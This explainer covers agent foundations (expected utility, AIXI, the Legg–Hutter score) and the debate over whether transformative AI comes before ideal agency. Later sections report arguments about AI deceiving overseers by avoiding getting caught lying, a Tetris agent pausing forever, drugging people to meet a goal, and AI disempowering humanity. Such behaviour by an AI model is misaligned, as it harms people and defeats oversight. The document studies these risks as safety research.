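# Whether transformative AI arrives before AI behaves like an ideal agent

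## Ideal agents, transformative AI and the gap between them

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research aimed at developing a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Much of the work concerns ideal agents, which always make the best choice their information allows. Researchers hope such a theory will help people understand and control AI systems more capable than today's. Critics object that AI could change the world, or do it great harm, before its behavior comes close to ideal.

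### Choosing by expected utility

The standard account of ideal choice is expected utility theory. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the bet an average value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, while refusing is worth £0. Someone who cared only about the average amount of money would take the bet.

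To get from this sum to a general theory, replace money with utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. A person who needs their last £4 for the bus home might put the loss at −15 and the win at 10. For that person the bet comes out at −2.5, and refusing is better. The theory also replaces objective chances, which people rarely know, with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. Someone who suspects a trick coin and gives heads a credence of only 0.2 should refuse even if money is all they care about, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2. In general form, the expected utility of an act *a* is

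$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *S* is the set of ways the world could be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and *U(s_a)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An ideal agent always takes the act with the highest total. The word "ideal" carries no moral praise here, since an agent could pursue a terrible goal ideally.

An ideal agent only has to act as if it had a utility function and calculated with it, whether or not it really does. Bales notes that this weaker claim is enough for predicting behavior. Representation theorems in decision theory give conditions under which the claim holds. One condition is that the agent's preferences must not run in a circle, as they would if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

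### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

Expected utility theory takes an agent's beliefs as given and leaves open how an agent in an unfamiliar world should form them. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an answer called AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns and acts. At each turn the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a numerical reward.

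*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this arrangement with a game. The environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads before they settle. A correct guess earns both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the player should always guess one. But the player doesn't know that the coins are fair, so a good learner would keep count and switch to guessing two if heads kept turning up.

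AIXI does this with a vastly larger set of possibilities. It starts with every computable environment, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, and weights each by its simplicity, halving the weight for every additional bit in the environment's shortest program. Intelligence tests rely on the same preference for simplicity when they give the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask for the next one. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth, but 10 is considered the intelligent answer.

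As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight away from environments that predicted them badly. Before each move, it looks ahead through its possible actions and the environment's possible responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because learning how the world works often leads to more reward later.

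AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average over all these environments, with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a single environment, and Legg and Hutter give an example where good reasoning leads to a worse result. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" Each yes wins the note, except that the thirteenth gets the player shot. Any sensible player will have learned to say yes by then, while a player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive.

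The same ingredients yield a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter began with a verbal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula, the Legg–Hutter score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
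- μ (mu) is one environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −*K*(μ) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
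- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. However, no computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

AIXI is also unrealistic because it is separate from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, liken it to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so it can change itself and has to reason about itself.

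### Why researchers study agents that nobody can build

Demski and Garrabrant treat AIXI partly as a foil and partly as an inspiration. They feel they understand how it works, and they want to understand agents inside the world equally well. Both wrote as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work in agent foundations was done. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair compares the goal to what Newton's *Principia* did for the motion of physical objects, and to what the Church–Turing thesis, an account of what any computer can and cannot do, did for computing.

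In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess to argue for starting from an ideal. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution: consider every move, every reply to it and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. Nobody can build the complete tree of moves, but the idea of it showed programmers what their practical shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone could justify confidence in a chess heuristic without understanding the idealized solution. They wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, and they wanted it early. No designs for smarter-than-human systems existed in 2014, so the useful problems to work on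 were those that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face.

This aim explains why researchers in the field rely on theorems and run few experiments. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair writes that experiments on existing models would not be useful for this work because those models do not display the phenomenon it concerns. Some researchers in the field instead try to work out which systems count as agents, and others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle.

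### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, not by how it makes decisions. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under its more detailed test, AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost. AI-based surveillance or weapons could also qualify if they drove the transition themselves.

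Readers tended to underestimate how large a change Open Philanthropy had in mind. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

An AI with narrow abilities can count as transformative if its effect is large enough. Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI to include systems that lack many human abilities, such as one that speeds up science by analyzing the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments.

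### How developers build today's systems

The most capable general-purpose systems of 2026 have language models at their core. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems.

In pre-training, the first big stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, which learns to predict each next piece of text from what comes before. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model" that has learned a great deal about the world through predicting what people write.

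Post-training refines the base model. Developers may train it further on examples from a particular field, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalizes those they don't. The reward can come from human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which lets the models solve harder problems but requires more computation.

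Developers then add software around the model, called "scaffolding", that lets it plan ahead, use tools such as a web browser and act on a computer. The industry calls a system that works this way over many steps an agent. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about the model of that name, reports that in the company's own testing Fable could run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

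In training, developers choose the data and the rewards, and the training algorithm finds model weights that do well on them. Nobody has to write down a utility function for the finished model, or a list of possible worlds with their probabilities. People have to find out afterwards whether the model behaves like an ideal agent.

### From human level to the limit

Google DeepMind's researchers have put human-level AI and AIXI on a single scale. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report that first appeared in June 2026 and counts both Legg and Hutter among its authors, use the Legg–Hutter score as a loose guide to what "more intelligent" means. They mark three points:

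| Point on the scale | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do |
| Universal AI | AIXI, the theoretical endpoint, which real systems can only approximate from below |

The superintelligence Genewein and colleagues have in mind would at least reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do the work perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with later technology might build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

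Transformative AI has no fixed place on this scale of general ability, because it is defined by its consequences. A system with narrow but important strengths could be transformative without reaching the level of AGI.

Genewein and colleagues write that "a significant gap between today's AI practice and AIXI theory persists". They think pre-training a huge model to predict text resembles AIXI's universal prediction with limited resources, and following AIXI's example would mean adding explicit planning. They consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning and scaffolding already provide that planning. They also allow that people may build superintelligence before anyone has united the theory with the practice.

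Statements about endpoints of this kind are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens in the limit, as some quantity grows without end. For example, the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin approaches one half as the number of tosses grows, but this gives little help with a short run. After 10 tosses, the chance that the share lies between 49% and 51% is only about one in four, because only exactly five heads falls in that range. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is above 95%. The early stretch, where results can still be far from the limit, is called pre-asymptotic. To know how long it lasts, one needs to know the rate of convergence as well as the limit. This rate is easy to calculate for coins, and theorems about prediction error provide similar information for some idealized learners.

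An AI approaches the ideal-agent limit as its behavior gets closer to that of an ideal agent. People disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive while AI is still far from this limit. Those who think it may well expect that AI could automate research or cause a catastrophe while theories of ideal agents still describe its behavior badly, which would make the theories a poor guide to the period that matters. Their opponents reply that a system becomes that useful or dangerous only once it is enough of an agent for the theories to apply.

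## The argument that theories of the limit miss the decisive period

A critic of research on ideal agents can accept every theorem in the field. The objection is about timing, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will reach the research threshold or the catastrophe threshold before it reaches the agency threshold.
2. Theories of ideal agents are a poor guide to systems short of the agency threshold.
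3. What happens in the meantime largely decides the outcome.

Therefore, people who want a good outcome should put their effort into the systems that developers actually build.

AI crosses the research threshold when it can do most of the work of AI research or another science. It crosses the catastrophe threshold when it could cause a global catastrophe or contribute decisively to one. It crosses the agency threshold when a system is agent-like enough for theories of ideal agents to predict its behavior well. If transformative systems arrive before any system crosses the agency threshold, the time between the two events is the interval before the limit.

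The conclusion needs all three premises. Someone could agree that AI will automate science while it is still a muddled and inconsistent agent, yet expect the interval before it behaves like an ideal agent to last only a few weeks and have no lasting effects. On that view, the theory would still cover nearly everything that matters. Someone else might expect a long and important interval but think that the theory gives decent rough predictions throughout.

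The argument also assumes that work on real systems would do more good than work on theories of the limit, which the critic has to show separately. Such a theory may be a poor guide to the decisive period and still be worth having if the alternatives are worse, and experiments on early systems could turn out to be a poor guide to later ones.

### Six possible orders

Leaving ties aside, AI can cross the three thresholds in six orders.

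| Order of the thresholds | Does AI become transformative or dangerous before the theory fits? |
|---|---|
| Research, catastrophe, agency | Yes, on both counts |
| Catastrophe, research, agency | Yes, on both counts, and the danger comes before most of the help |
| Research, agency, catastrophe | Only for research. The theory fits the systems that could cause a catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, agency, research | Only for catastrophe. The theory fits the systems that automate research |
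| Agency, research, catastrophe | No |
| Agency, catastrophe, research | No |

The timing premise is true in the first four rows and false in the last two. There is no reason to think the six orders are equally probable, so the premise isn't necessarily twice as likely to be true as false. The main reply to the argument depends on one of the last two orders occurring, or on a near tie.

Mixed orders are the hardest to judge. Suppose AI automates research, then becomes agent-like, then becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A defender of agent foundations can argue that the theory describes the very systems people should fear. A critic can reply that AIs will have done most of the safety work by then, perhaps including the theory itself. The two could agree on the order and still disagree about where to put effort, because they expect AI to do different amounts of the safety work before the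 dangerous systems arrive.

A table like this also makes the thresholds look sharper than they are. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology rather than one big step at human level. AI might then cross the research threshold years earlier in some sciences than in others. A system might also become agent-like in some ways before others. It might reliably refuse bets that are sure to lose money long before it pursued any goal for more than a few hours, so the theory could predict some of its behavior well and the rest badly.

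Whether transformative AI or ideal agency comes first matters only for systems general enough to do science or serious harm. A good chess program already pursues checkmate with great consistency, but that does not mean AI crossed the agency threshold decades ago.

### Better in the limit, worse on small problems

Sorting is a simple example from computer science of how a correct theory of the limit can mislead. Suppose two programs sort a list of *n* names. The simple one takes *n*² steps, and the clever one takes 100 *n* log₂ *n* steps, where log₂ *n* is roughly the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching 1.

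| Names in the list | Steps for the simple program | Steps for the clever program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3,322 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,439 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 996,578 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 13,287,712 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 2,000,000,000 |

The clever program's advantage keeps growing as lists get longer, and at a million names the simple program takes about 500 times as many steps. But the simple program takes fewer steps for every list of 2 to 996 names. Computer scientists who study the limit usually ignore the factor of 100, because slower growth eventually outweighs any fixed factor. For somebody with 200 names to sort, that factor makes the clever program take almost four times as many steps as the simple one.

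The critic thinks AI may be in a similar position. An agent with unlimited computing power would act best by considering every possible world and every plan. But developers have limited computing power, and they may get further by training a network to imitate people, even if explicit planning would do better in the limit. In that case, a correct theory of the planner would poorly describe the AI people are using.

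The sorting example can show only that the critic's claim about theory might be true. Anyone can calculate the list length at which one sorting program overtakes the other, because both formulas are known, but no one has a formula for how far a given AI system is from an ideal agent or how quickly the gap closes. The example also suggests a reply to the critic, since a programmer whose lists will soon grow past a thousand names has good reason to study the clever program now.

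Google DeepMind's account of progress toward superintelligence gives the critic a little support. Genewein and colleagues describe Universal AI as "theoretically well understood", but they use trends in hardware, spending and efficiency to estimate how fast AI may approach it. They multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and round the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. They don't derive any of these numbers from AIXI. Still, the theory might be more useful for predicting how a system will behave than for forecasting the pace of progress.

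### How the argument developed

Three researchers supplied most of the pieces, and each had a somewhat different complaint.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the ensuing debate. Ngo used it for a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a planet or a billiard ball, but no formula that simple gives an animal's evolutionary fitness. A thick white coat helps a fox in the Arctic and would probably kill it in the Sahara, so assessing fitness requires knowing about the whole animal and where it lives. Ngo suspected that intelligence was closer to fitness, and doubted that a neat theory of it existed.

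Ngo later came to see the dispute as being about whether studying agents in the limit of unbounded intelligence helps people understand the particular systems that worry them. It may not help if the limit makes no sense. Biologists can say that one fox is fitter than another, but this doesn't give them a concept of a perfectly fit fox. Perfect rationality might overextend the idea of rationality in the same way. This doubt is more radical than the argument about timing, which works even if the ideal is well defined but too far away. Ngo has since moved close to the realism he originally criticized.

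In the debate that followed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more practical objection about precision. As *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs it, people can seldom use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it, and real AI systems are at least that far above mathematical theories of rationality. In computing, engineers build processors out of logic gates, operating systems on top of processors and web browsers on top of operating systems. This works because each part almost always behaves exactly as specified. If a theory of agents is only roughly right, its errors accumulate before anyone reaches a working neural network. The same page notes a possible answer from Abram Demski, who thinks learning how to build agents from the ground up would help people predict other AI systems at least roughly.

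Shah's best-known contribution is about what the word "maximizer" rules out. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a sensible agent must maximize expected utility, because any other way of choosing is sometimes worse than an available alternative and never better. Some people went on to infer that a very intelligent AI would be a maximizer and therefore dangerous. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a post from 2018, objected that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take whatever the agent does, and define

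$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program that prints "no" in reply to every question scores 1 each time by this measure, and no other behavior could score higher. The program therefore counts as a perfect maximizer, though it isn't trying to bring anything about.

This seems to make the representation theorems of decision theory empty. Shah explains that most of their conditions concern gambles. If the agent knows what each action will lead to, the only remaining condition is that its preferences must not be circular, and ranking whatever the agent did above everything else satisfies that condition. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility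 function that ranks that history highest.

Shah's point would hold for a machine of any intelligence, so it has no bearing on which threshold comes first. It does show that the agency threshold needs a stricter definition than being a maximizer, since even the program that prints "no" is one. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) uses a stricter sense, in which a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Shah argues only that intelligence alone does not guarantee goal-directed systems, and leaves open that people might build them on purpose.

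Katja Grace's 2021 reply to Shah argues that there is a force toward goal-directed behavior. This is a weaker claim than a proof that AI systems will be goal-directed, but it may be all that a defender of the theory needs. However, the strength of the force affects how soon AI systems become goal-directed. If the pressure on them to become coherent is real but weak, Grace could be right about where AI is heading, and the critic could also be right that transformative AI will arrive before AI behaves like an ideal agent.

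By 2021 the participants were arguing directly about the order of the thresholds. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which achievements could come before disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was comfortable with the idea that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. He was not comfortable with the idea that it would design molecular machinery first, which he considered a different order of problem because it offered a way to change the course of events and the proof did not. By his standard, even an AI proof of the hypothesis would leave the order of the thresholds open. Both sides accepted that AI would do impressive things early on, but they disagreed about whether any of those things would be decisive.

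Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) made the fullest case that transformative AI would arrive before AI behaves like an ideal agent. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote the post in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky often describes a system that easily builds nanotechnology and overpowers humanity. Christiano thinks that by the time such a system exists, other AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

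The argument is based on how developers train and use AI. Training favors systems that do impressive things, so any system able to invent nanotechnology will have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. Early transformative systems will probably learn on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that at first involve many people. AI also runs fast and cheaply, so it could transform the world while still being worse than humans at many things. Christiano originally added that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete, but withdrew this claim after a commenter questioned it. He still thought the systems could contribute a lot to alignment work.

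In the same post, Christiano makes the central complaint of the timing argument, which is that Yudkowsky finds important long-run considerations and then simply asserts that they matter in the short term. One example is the idea that AI systems will cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano expects early systems to be far too messy for that, so they would have to judge one another by behavior, much as people do.

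Christiano is still worried about the early period. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately disempower humanity, and he expects the step from "large impact on the world" to an unrecognizable world to take years, with a real chance of months. He also says that the disagreements in the post are "mostly stated without argument", so they are better read as an expert's forecasts than as proof.

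The forecasts also do not fully establish the timing premise. Christiano compares the power of early useful systems with that of later ones that could overpower humanity, whereas the agency threshold concerns how consistently a system pursues its goals. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, for example, is perfectly consistent despite having little power. Christiano's picture therefore supports the premise only if the early systems are poor agents as well as limited in power. The picture of many small tasks makes this plausible, although a large project made of such tasks might pursue its goal more consistently than any of its parts.

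A commenter on Christiano's post thought that the first superintelligent systems probably won't be planners that rely on exotic decision theory. Those systems might discover that such planners are especially powerful and try to build them, but the commenter hoped people could leave that problem to AI research assistants that are already aligned. If that worked, the period before such planners exist would be decisive. That would require people to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than humans, and a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* identifies this as the difficulty.

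### Why it isn't enough that today's models are inconsistent

The timing premise is about whichever systems first automate research or become able to cause a catastrophe. People often make the simpler claim that today's neural networks don't maximize anything. For example, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question on different days. But even if today's models are far from ideal agents, developers could make them much more agent-like before either of those things happened. They have a commercial reason to try, because customers want systems that get things done.

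The simpler point becomes better evidence as the research threshold gets closer. Systems that automate most research next year would probably resemble the ones in use now, but systems that first do so in thirty years may have little in common with them. Some of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list from 2026 suggest that the threshold is closer than it was. AI constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and it helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks, though neither achievement amounts to doing most of the work in a science.

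The inference is much stronger in the other direction. If general-purpose models already behaved like ideal agents but had not yet automated research or become able to cause a catastrophe, the timing premise would be false.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test the timing premise by measuring, across successive models, how much research each can do unaided and how consistently it pursues goals. To measure consistency, they could offer a model the same choice in different words, look for circular preferences, or give it a long project and check whether it is still working toward the original aim a week later. It would support the premise if research ability rose while consistency stayed flat, and the reply if both rose together. The tests would have to cover whole systems, including their tools and their hundreds of cooperating copies, because a group can be more or less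 consistent than its members.

The fairest test of the claim that the theory is a poor guide is to write down the theory's predictions in advance and compare them with those of a simpler rule, such as "the model will do what people did in similar training examples". The predictions would need to be specific, because "it will maximize some utility function" fits every possible result, as Shah's construction shows. A mathematical result could also count against the claim if it bounded how wrong the theory can be about a system at a given distance from the ideal.

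The importance of the interval is harder to test before it arrives. Researchers can get some indirect evidence by checking whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, and whether people can verify the alignment research that AI produces. If early systems spend several years designing their successors and pass on their own goals and safeguards, mistakes made in that period could be very hard to undo. If the interval lasts a few weeks and a new method of building AI then replaces everything that came before, the interval will matter much less.

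## The reply that danger begins where systems become agent-like enough

Defenders of agent foundations usually answer the timing argument by denying its first premise. In their view, a system that can transform or wreck the world must be very good at steering toward outcomes that are hard to achieve, and any system that good at steering is already enough of an agent for the theory to apply. There would then be little or no time between the arrival of transformative AI and the arrival of AI that behaves like an ideal agent.

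People have given three main arguments for this reply. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that whatever produces a very powerful system will also have removed most of its visible inconsistencies. Steven Byrnes thinks that only a search for actions that achieve goals can take AI far beyond what people already know. Thane Ruthenis argues that today's well-behaved AIs are the wrong systems to use as evidence.

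### What heavy optimization removes

The argument from selection comes from *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky and a co-editor last updated in December 2015. Its thesis is that an agent powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives will probably have gone through strong and general optimization. Optimization here means any process that keeps changing a system to get better results, such as training, engineering or natural selection.

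Yudkowsky gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of making a powerful agent involve a great deal of optimization, so the agent would already be optimized when it was built. An agent that powerful would also go on to optimize itself. He put the probability of the thesis at 75%, the same figure that two independent arguments would give if each had an even chance of being right.

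Yudkowsky allows one kind of exception. Someone might get a powerful system by applying enormous computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. He thinks preventing this would be harder than building the system, because people would have to keep control of something very capable.

It is hard to say whether language models fall under this exception. Developers did make them by applying huge amounts of computing power to known training algorithms, but that training is itself a powerful form of optimization. One critic similarly objected to the word "optimized" because Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, is both well known and highly optimized for its job. A reader on Arbital, the website that hosted the entry, wondered whether "general" meant pressure on many abilities at once or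 pressure toward becoming a general optimizer. Training a language model could apply the first kind of pressure without the second. Learning to predict text puts pressure on many abilities, but a good predictor of inconsistent people will write inconsistent things.

Yudkowsky argues from optimization to coherence using a companion thesis, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Suppose an agent would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi each time. After three rides it is back where it started and $150 poorer. Fixing this doesn't require decision theory, since the agent or its programmers may notice the wasted money, or a training algorithm may reinforce cheaper behavior. As optimization removes such losses, the agent's behavior becomes more coherent.

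Yudkowsky does not expect agents to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability, then think of a lemma that would help prove it, and give the theorem and lemma together a higher probability than it first gave the theorem alone. A conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts, so an observer who compared the two answers would see a violation, even though the agent never held both beliefs at once. Yudkowsky instead claims that if humans can predict that an agent will make a large and harmful mistake of this kind, the agent should be able to find and correct it with little effort.

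This standard is far easier to meet than AIXI's, and correspondingly less informative. A chess spectator who trusts a grandmaster not to make obvious blunders still can't predict the next move. Similarly, Yudkowsky's thesis would be a reason to avoid safety plans that depend on an AI making foreseeable mistakes, but it would not reveal the AI's goals. He also lists ways the thesis could fail: training might leave some type of incoherence in place, some incoherence might do the agent no harm, or there might be an undiscovered alternative that is better than expected utility theory. He advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out to be incoherent.

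### The plan and whatever finds it

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of recorded conversations about how hard alignment is. Ngo suggested that AIs could become much better than people at understanding the world while staying less agentic. He used "less agentic" to mean, roughly, having fewer large-scale motivations and less ability to pursue them for long. Such AIs might make a breakthrough in alignment before anyone built a system inclined to seize power.

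Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in consequentialist search, which means searching for actions that bring about a given outcome. He thinks it matters little whether the searcher has anything like human drives. He suggested imagining a broken time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs may well kill its operators if killing them would lead to more paperclips.

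Ngo then proposed a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But a user could enter the actual world as the hypothetical situation, and the system would then produce plans for the actual world. He thought the danger depended on how hard the system had to work to find its plan. He jokingly offered a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe because it doesn't search for anything. A plan that would work has to account for a vast number of complicated facts, and a system that can find it could probably use the same facts for other ends. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would almost certainly learn to drive blue ones too.

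A system does not have to be an ideal agent for any of this to apply. Yudkowsky's example was a cat, which can catch a mouse from many starting positions without a general-purpose planner. Past successes and failures have adjusted many small parts of its brain so that they all work toward catching the mouse. People also fall short of the ideal, and he thinks their actions succeed only insofar as they "shadow" it. He compared this to arithmetic, where nobody can check a statement against every number, but a chain of correct steps still leads to a statement that is true of all of them.

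### How much agency is enough

The cat and the time machine help explain how a muddled system could be dangerous. For the reply to work, systems must also become dangerous at about the point where theories of ideal agents start to predict their behavior well. But the amount of agency that makes a system dangerous could be very different from the amount at which those theories predict well.

People are the obvious case. They have transformed the planet, built nuclear weapons and flown to the Moon, yet economists can easily get them to choose inconsistently. In a simplified version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a nine-in-ten chance of getting nothing added to both options, so no utility function fits both preferences. Yudkowsky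 shows in the Arbital entry on coherence that someone with both preferences would pay a penny to swap the 10% chance for the 9% chance and then, on learning that they had escaped the nine-in-ten chance of nothing, pay another penny to swap back to what is now a certain $1 million.

Ngo argued that human-level agents have many peculiarities that one wouldn't expect from Yudkowsky's account, so AIs of roughly that level could have them too. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would have to be noticeably better than people at something like nanoengineering to change the course of events, since otherwise people could do the job themselves. He also thought that the peculiarities begin to fade near the top of the human range, and gave the example of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped develop utility theory. But von Neumann's knowledge of utility functions is poor evidence that he behaved as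 if he had one. And an AI no cleverer than a person could still achieve things that people can't if it ran much faster or in millions of copies.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a case in which Yudkowsky may have relied too heavily on an abstraction. In a 2008 debate, he had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable. Developers then made enormous progress without it, mostly by training larger networks on more hardware. Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed this possibility, but maintained that his arguments about self-improvement still held for the situations they described and that AI had become powerful by another route first.

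The critic of agent foundations expects something very similar to happen again. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement and consequentialism were quite different ideas, and objected that calling the world messy does not establish which way a prediction will err. Ngo thought it did, because messiness tends to make high-level abstractions less applicable. The past miss shows that a sound theory can be about the wrong period, though one case cannot show that the theory of ideal agents will also arrive too late to be useful.

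### Imitation or search

Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might do without search by memorizing and recombining an immense number of shallow patterns, and that in principle this could even be enough to design nanotechnology. In 2021 he called that outcome one of the more plausible miracles. Language models have since become capable enough to make the possibility worth taking seriously, and Byrnes addresses it directly.

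In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes starts from the observation that impressive feats don't happen by chance. Random actions would almost never build a successful company or a new science, so if an AI does these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One is imitative learning, in which a model learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a language model can turn a prediction directly into an action. Once it has learned that the next letter will be "a", it can output "a". A person who watches a skateboarder, by contrast, learns what skateboarding looks like but still has to want to skateboard before trying it.

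The other explanation is consequentialist search. Byrnes argues that AIs built around it are ruthless unless their programmers find a way to prevent this. Such an AI might drug a person if given the goal of making them happy. If training punishes lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. His evidence comes mainly from older reinforcement learning systems, including one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

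Byrnes believes that today's language models get almost all their ability from imitation. To show what he means, he guesses at a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof after each stage of training. One can restate his guesses in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | |
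| After pre-training | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pre-training accounts for about 95% of the doublings, but the last two stages raise the model's success rate from one in a thousand to three in ten. Someone who wants to know when AI will become useful might therefore give those stages more weight than Byrnes does.

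Byrnes thinks that if language models always depend mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence with another kind of AI that relies on search. He expects this outcome, but someone might instead find a way to take language models to superintelligence, which he thinks would require giving them the full power of search. He concludes that in both cases superintelligence would be ruthless by default, meaning without safety techniques that nobody has yet invented.

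Even if Byrnes is right, the timing premise could still be true, because AI may cross the research or catastrophe threshold while well short of superintelligence. If imitators can do most of the work of science, the research threshold comes first. Byrnes argues separately that imitators could not keep inventing new fields on their own, based on a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box for centuries.

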